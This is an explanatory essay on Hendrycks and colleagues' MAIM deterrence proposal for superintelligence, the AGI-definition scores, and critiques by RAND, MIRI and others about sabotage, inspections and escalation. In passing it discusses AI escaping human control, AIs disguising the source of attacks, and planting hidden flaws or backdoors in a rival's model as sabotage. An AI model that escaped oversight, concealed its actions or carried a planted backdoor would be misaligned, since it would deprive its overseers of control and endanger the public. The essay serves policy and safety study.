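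Superintelligence Strategy also proposes an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, since even a rumour of a bunker could alarm a rival. The idea draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first.

Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in. The inspectors might be AIs, which could examine a company's code and report only whether it had broken the rules, without revealing its secrets. Superintelligence Strategy describes this idea as speculative. It also mentions a joint off-switch that several states could use to halt a project.

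Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. They write in the abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in an appendix they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". Governments can already damage each other's data centres, but deterrence also requires a shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. The most likely reading is that only this understanding is still missing.

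In the same appendix, the authors deny that they advocate bombing anyone's data centres, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. This is partly fair, but they also recommend that states expand their arsenals of cyberattacks against AI projects, so they are giving policy advice as well as describing the world.

Hendrycks and his coauthors don't want the standoff to last forever. They hope AI will make states richer and give them more to lose from conflict. Once relations improve, states could carry out a slow recursion under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. It is unclear how they would get the risk anywhere near Compton's threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes safeguards such as cutting the AIs off from the internet and having them check each other's code, but expects these to provide only some control.

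### The strategies they reject

Superintelligence Strategy compares its plan with three others. The first is to leave developers alone, with no mandatory tests, no limits on chip exports and no objection to publishing powerful models. Its supporters argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that a new virus spreads faster than scientists can develop a cure. They add that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, and that water plants and power grids often run old software that nobody can quickly repair.

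*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which every country stops once its AIs reach some dangerous ability, such as hacking. Militaries want those abilities, and without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on in secret. This objection applies to a pause that depends on goodwill. MAIM might itself delay superintelligence, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

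The third strategy is a race for monopoly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Superintelligence Strategy describes such a project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. China could watch it by satellite and would have strong reason to attack before it succeeded. The paper predicts that Beijing would treat the attempt as a severe escalation even if the United States got ahead and kept control without producing a superweapon.

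Superintelligence Strategy mentions an international laboratory modelled on CERN as a variant of the monopoly strategy. Hendrycks and his CAIS colleagues had suggested such a laboratory in 2023. In 2025, he and his new co-authors set it aside in one sentence, without discussing its merits, because policymakers had shown less interest in it.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose, but terrorists may not, so Superintelligence Strategy proposes limiting their access to capable AI. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and a capable AI could supply much of what such a group lacks.

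Superintelligence Strategy first proposes controls on chips, which it says states should treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and would have to report any resale. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also determine which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points, and it could shut down if a smuggler moved it. These controls are worthwhile only while powerful AI needs a lot of chips. The paper reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its benchmark performance, but acknowledges that AI development may one day need less computing power.

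The second control is on model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. A company can't take weights back once it has published them, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist.

Superintelligence Strategy proposes that companies protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but not from the best foreign spies. Full protection could take years and would drive out Chinese researchers, who make up more than 10 percent of the research staff at most American AI companies. It would also make MAIM more dangerous, because a rival that can't see into a laboratory has more reason to bomb it.

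The remaining controls apply to models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests and would filter their answers. A virologist could get fuller access after proving who they were. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would share legal responsibility if someone used their AI to cause mass harm.

### Staying strong

The largest competitiveness issue is Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the West's advanced AI chips. According to the paper, many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade above 10 percent. An invasion would cut off the West's supply, while China has been spending heavily on its own chip factories. Superintelligence Strategy recommends that Western governments subsidise chip factories at home, even though these cost more to build, and that the United States make immigration easier for AI scientists.

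Superintelligence Strategy proposes that armies secure their own supply of drones and use AI in command and cyberattacks. It accepts that officers can't approve every small engagement, but it would require human approval for serious escalations. This is meant to prevent a machine's mistake from starting a "flash war", in which fighting would escalate as suddenly as the stock market crashed in 2010.

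Superintelligence Strategy proposes holding AI agents to duties adapted from those the law already imposes on people. An agent would have to take reasonable care not to harm the public, avoid outright lies and put its client's interests ahead of its own. Each agent would carry an identity linking it to a person or company that courts could hold responsible. Governments would postpone any question of rights for AIs. To spread power as well as money after mass automation, governments could give every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, to use or rent out.

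This part fits awkwardly with Hendrycks's 2023 argument about competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* repeats that argument under the name "erosion of control", and its main remedies are the duty of loyalty to clients and better AI forecasts for decision-makers. Neither removes the competitive pressure, and telling states to adopt AI faster in their armies and economies probably adds to it.

### How close is AGI?

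The strategy is urgent only if such powerful systems are near. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the term AGI "not very useful", because an AI can solve hard physics problems and still miscount the letters in a word. Seven months later, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published a way to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* defines the term as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Schmidt and Bengio are among the paper's more than 30 co-authors.

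They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the authors chose ten, each worth 10 percent of the total score. They then adapted human tests of these abilities for AI, with a score of 100 percent meaning AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
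|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning from new experience | 0 | 0 |
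| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Scores rose 30 points in about two years, including 13 points in mathematics and reasoning. The most striking result is that the models scored zero on memory storage. In one sample question, the AI must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Developers work around the problem by giving models long documents at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

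The main objection to the method is that the total depends on choices psychology doesn't settle. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 51 percent. If the scorers multiplied the ten results instead of adding them, both models would get zero. The authors compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is an argument against adding. They acknowledge that a model could score 90 percent and still have a crippling form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

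*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the method with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the tests its model does best. But it says that the weights and the way human tests are adapted are discretionary, and that covering many abilities is different from coping with new conditions. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, makes a looser complaint. Its example is a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you asked for and then tells you how awful you look. The author thinks language models lack something that most people have, though nobody can quite define it. That makes the complaint hard to test, but it is a fair warning against inferring a mind from ten test scores.

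Hendrycks and his co-authors thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined each missing ability. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of them, including vision and hearing, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, who had worked on the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Hendrycks contributed to the article, but the forecast is only Khoja's.

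In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The 57 percent is therefore a poor guide to current models, and readers can't use the site to check Hodak's claim that current models already amount to AGI. The warning about extinction that Hendrycks published in AI Frontiers that September doesn't depend on the score, since an AI could be dangerous enough to cause extinction without having all ten abilities.

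The recursion that MAIM is meant to prevent could also begin before AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, treats "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people, as separate from AGI and says it could arrive before or after it. GPT-5 scored zero for keeping a musical beat. A successor could fail that test too, and so fall short of AGI, but still be good enough at AI research to set off the crisis that Hendrycks fears.

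## Would the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

MAIM can prevent a race only if states expect their rivals to sabotage a bid for superintelligence and expect the sabotage to work. Critics have doubted both. Hendrycks and his CAIS colleague Adam Khoja answered the early critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims that must hold and gives a rough probability for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

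1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If China does that, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney draws two conclusions from the claims. The descriptive one is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative one is that this is the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about. Someone could accept the first conclusion but reject the second because they think this path is too dangerous.

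Delaney's figures also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. A war over AI would start this way, though not every such case would end in war.

### Seeing a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that rivals could miss a dangerous project in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which appeared in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to spot. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply developed R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and that a breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence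 agencies to understand.

He worries about mistakes in both directions. The United States might overlook a powerful new design in China, or it might attack because China was stockpiling chips that were only meant for an ordinary cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 100 large AI projects is a bid for superintelligence, and that spies recognise such a bid 90 percent of the time but misjudge 5 percent of the harmless projects. They would raise between five and six false alarms for every correct one.

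A false alarm of another kind nearly caused a clash in the spring of 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The suspected threat was not an AI project, but a ship's cargo is probably easier to check than the purpose of a training run.

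Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself, since rivals would be frightened and badly informed even without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to respond. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but it makes mistakes more dangerous, because states would come to treat an attack as the normal response to a suspicious project.

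Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors. But David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project it can't detect without those inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary spying, and they call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Spying works better for China than for the United States, however. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

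### Deciding when to act

Even with perfect spying, a government would not know when to attack. Hendrycks proposes a recursion as the line for attacking, but Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. AIs already help with AI research, and their contribution grows smoothly. A developer could therefore approach full automation of that research in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A model can also gain abilities after training, when developers give it better tools, so even its makers can't be sure beforehand how close to the line it will come.

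Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly says that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

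These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they are easier cases than AI research. Everyone notices a blackout, and both sides can see the same jet on radar. Two governments, however, could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether people still direct its research.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. He doesn't object to force in principle. His essay opens with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

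An early line is easier to police, but it means giving up some of the benefits of better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could one day support earlier lines. They still disagree with Abecassis, largely about how much progress to give up for a wider margin of safety.

### Stopping a determined state

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised a more basic problem in March 2025, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well risk the attack.

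A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose a state gains G if it finishes first, loses C if a rival sabotages it, and gets nothing if it gives up. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, racing is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × C

This is negative, and the state is deterred, only when p is greater than G/(G + C). That threshold is 50 percent if G equals C, and about 91 percent if G is ten times C.

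C includes only what the state loses beyond what it would lose by giving up. If the RAND analysis is right, that may be little more than the money it has spent, so only near-certain sabotage would deter it. Rivals could raise C by threatening targets unrelated to AI. But Abecassis warns that this would replace deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

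Fear of losing control has the opposite effect because it lowers G. Suppose C is 1, and the state gains 10 if it finishes first and keeps control of its AI but loses 50 if the AI escapes.

| Chance of losing control | Average gain from finishing first | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 4 | 80% |
| 15% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | −2 | none |

With these numbers, a state that put the risk above about 17 percent would stop without any threat. Persuading leaders that they could lose control might therefore do more to prevent a race than better cyberweapons would.

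Fear of a rival raises G again, because finishing first also protects a state from domination. If G starts out equal to C and avoiding domination doubles it, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent. MAIM therefore has to restrain both sides at once, or the restrained side will have more reason to cheat.

Critics doubt that the chance of successful sabotage is near these thresholds. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, China and the United States often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on more slowly. He admits the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state could move its training to other sites or underground. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability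 on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that data centres are hard to bury, and add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take money and time away from research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a state raced anyway. Sabotage would slow it down, and threats against recursion in particular might push it towards safer methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended.

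This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM would be useless, but giving it means accepting much of the RAND authors' point. Slowing a race is a more modest aim than the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which no state dares to start one.

Delaney suggests what may be the most promising form of sabotage. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons. Saved copies would not help much if nobody could tell which were clean.

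### Starting a war

A rival may also be too frightened of retaliation to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that vague lines deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it should also deter China from cutting the power to an American data centre, which is one of the overt cyberattacks on the escalation ladder.

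Secret sabotage is safer for the attacker, since the victim may not know whom to punish. But attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, as Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The safest attacks would therefore be the least useful, unless something like Delaney's hidden flaw worked.

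Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary failure won't receive that warning.

The RAND authors called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect other governments to come to accept this view, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the ethics, but escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack. The American government would probably regard an attack on a private company's data centre as an attack on the United States, whatever the company was building there.

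Whether the danger is worth accepting depends on the alternative. Delaney notes that if superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause, even some physical attacks could be justified to force that pause. Anyone who shares Hendrycks's 2023 estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in an arms race could reasonably accept a substantial risk of war to prevent the race. For someone who puts that chance at 5 percent, MAIM could easily be worse than the race.

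### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made mutual assured destruction work, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack them.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line | AI improves gradually |
| Both sides can see missiles coming | Rivals may not see a project or understand how powerful it is |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
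| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows whether advanced AI could prevent retaliation |
| Retaliation almost always works | Sabotage may fail |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the standoff | Governments don't yet operate on these principles |

Mazarr's deeper criticism is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff, which depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Each side threatened to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM states threaten to attack first, before a rival's project succeeds.

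Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say it doesn't matter. They say they made the comparison to help explain MAIM, which doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. A state may hesitate to build something that others will wreck, even if it never learns who wrecked it. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison.

This deals with several rows in the table, but it also means that the long nuclear peace can't be used as evidence for MAIM. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States held back from attacking China, a larger rival, in the 1960s.

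Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is real, but a saboteur can't wait indefinitely, because a rival that completed a superintelligence might be able to block any attack. The RAND authors feared that this pressure would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence would bring dominance. In his chapter of the collection, he argues that superintelligence could not reliably free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A rival could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the other country's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A state also could not test a disarming first strike before relying on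 it.

If leaders believed Fearon, they would have less to gain from racing and less reason to sabotage a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can't stake their security on his being right, since a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Mueller adds that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military value, but admits that AI companies have a strong incentive to do so.

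### Resilience instead of vulnerability

By 2026 RAND researchers were recommending nearly the opposite of MAIM. In April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure, the kind of hardening that *Superintelligence Strategy* wants states to avoid.

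Mazarr's plan depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate. If he is right, states have little need for MAIM. But if AI can suddenly speed up its own improvement, hidden and fortified data centres could cause the panic that Hendrycks fears.

Mazarr saw no sign that either government was thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Secret plans for sabotage would leave few public traces, so these observations are better evidence of official attitudes than of what spies and hackers are preparing.

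In public, the US government has relied on restricting China's access to chips. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* put recursive self-improvement at the center of the American debate over these controls. American policymakers are therefore worried about the process that MAIM is meant to deter, but they are debating a much less drastic way to slow it.

The two governments have also begun to talk. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the countries had held their first AI dialogue even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. In November, MacCarthy (2026),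 in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected more talks before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### Inspecting each other's AI

An alert system would be far less intrusive than the inspections a stable version of MAIM needs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and China might monitor each other. Each would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began. Companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint office would compare them with inventories of chips. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for access to the site.

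Daley's warning comes from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. AI inspectors would face a similar problem, because the access that reassures one country can expose the other's secrets. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating but also let them infer more from what they saw.

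He also thinks a country that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that the threat of sabotage could make such a lead too risky to pursue. But the threat has to be credible before inspections begin, when states know least about each other's projects.

Even willing governments would have trouble running the inspections. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither country had an institution with both the skill to test AI models and authority over national security.
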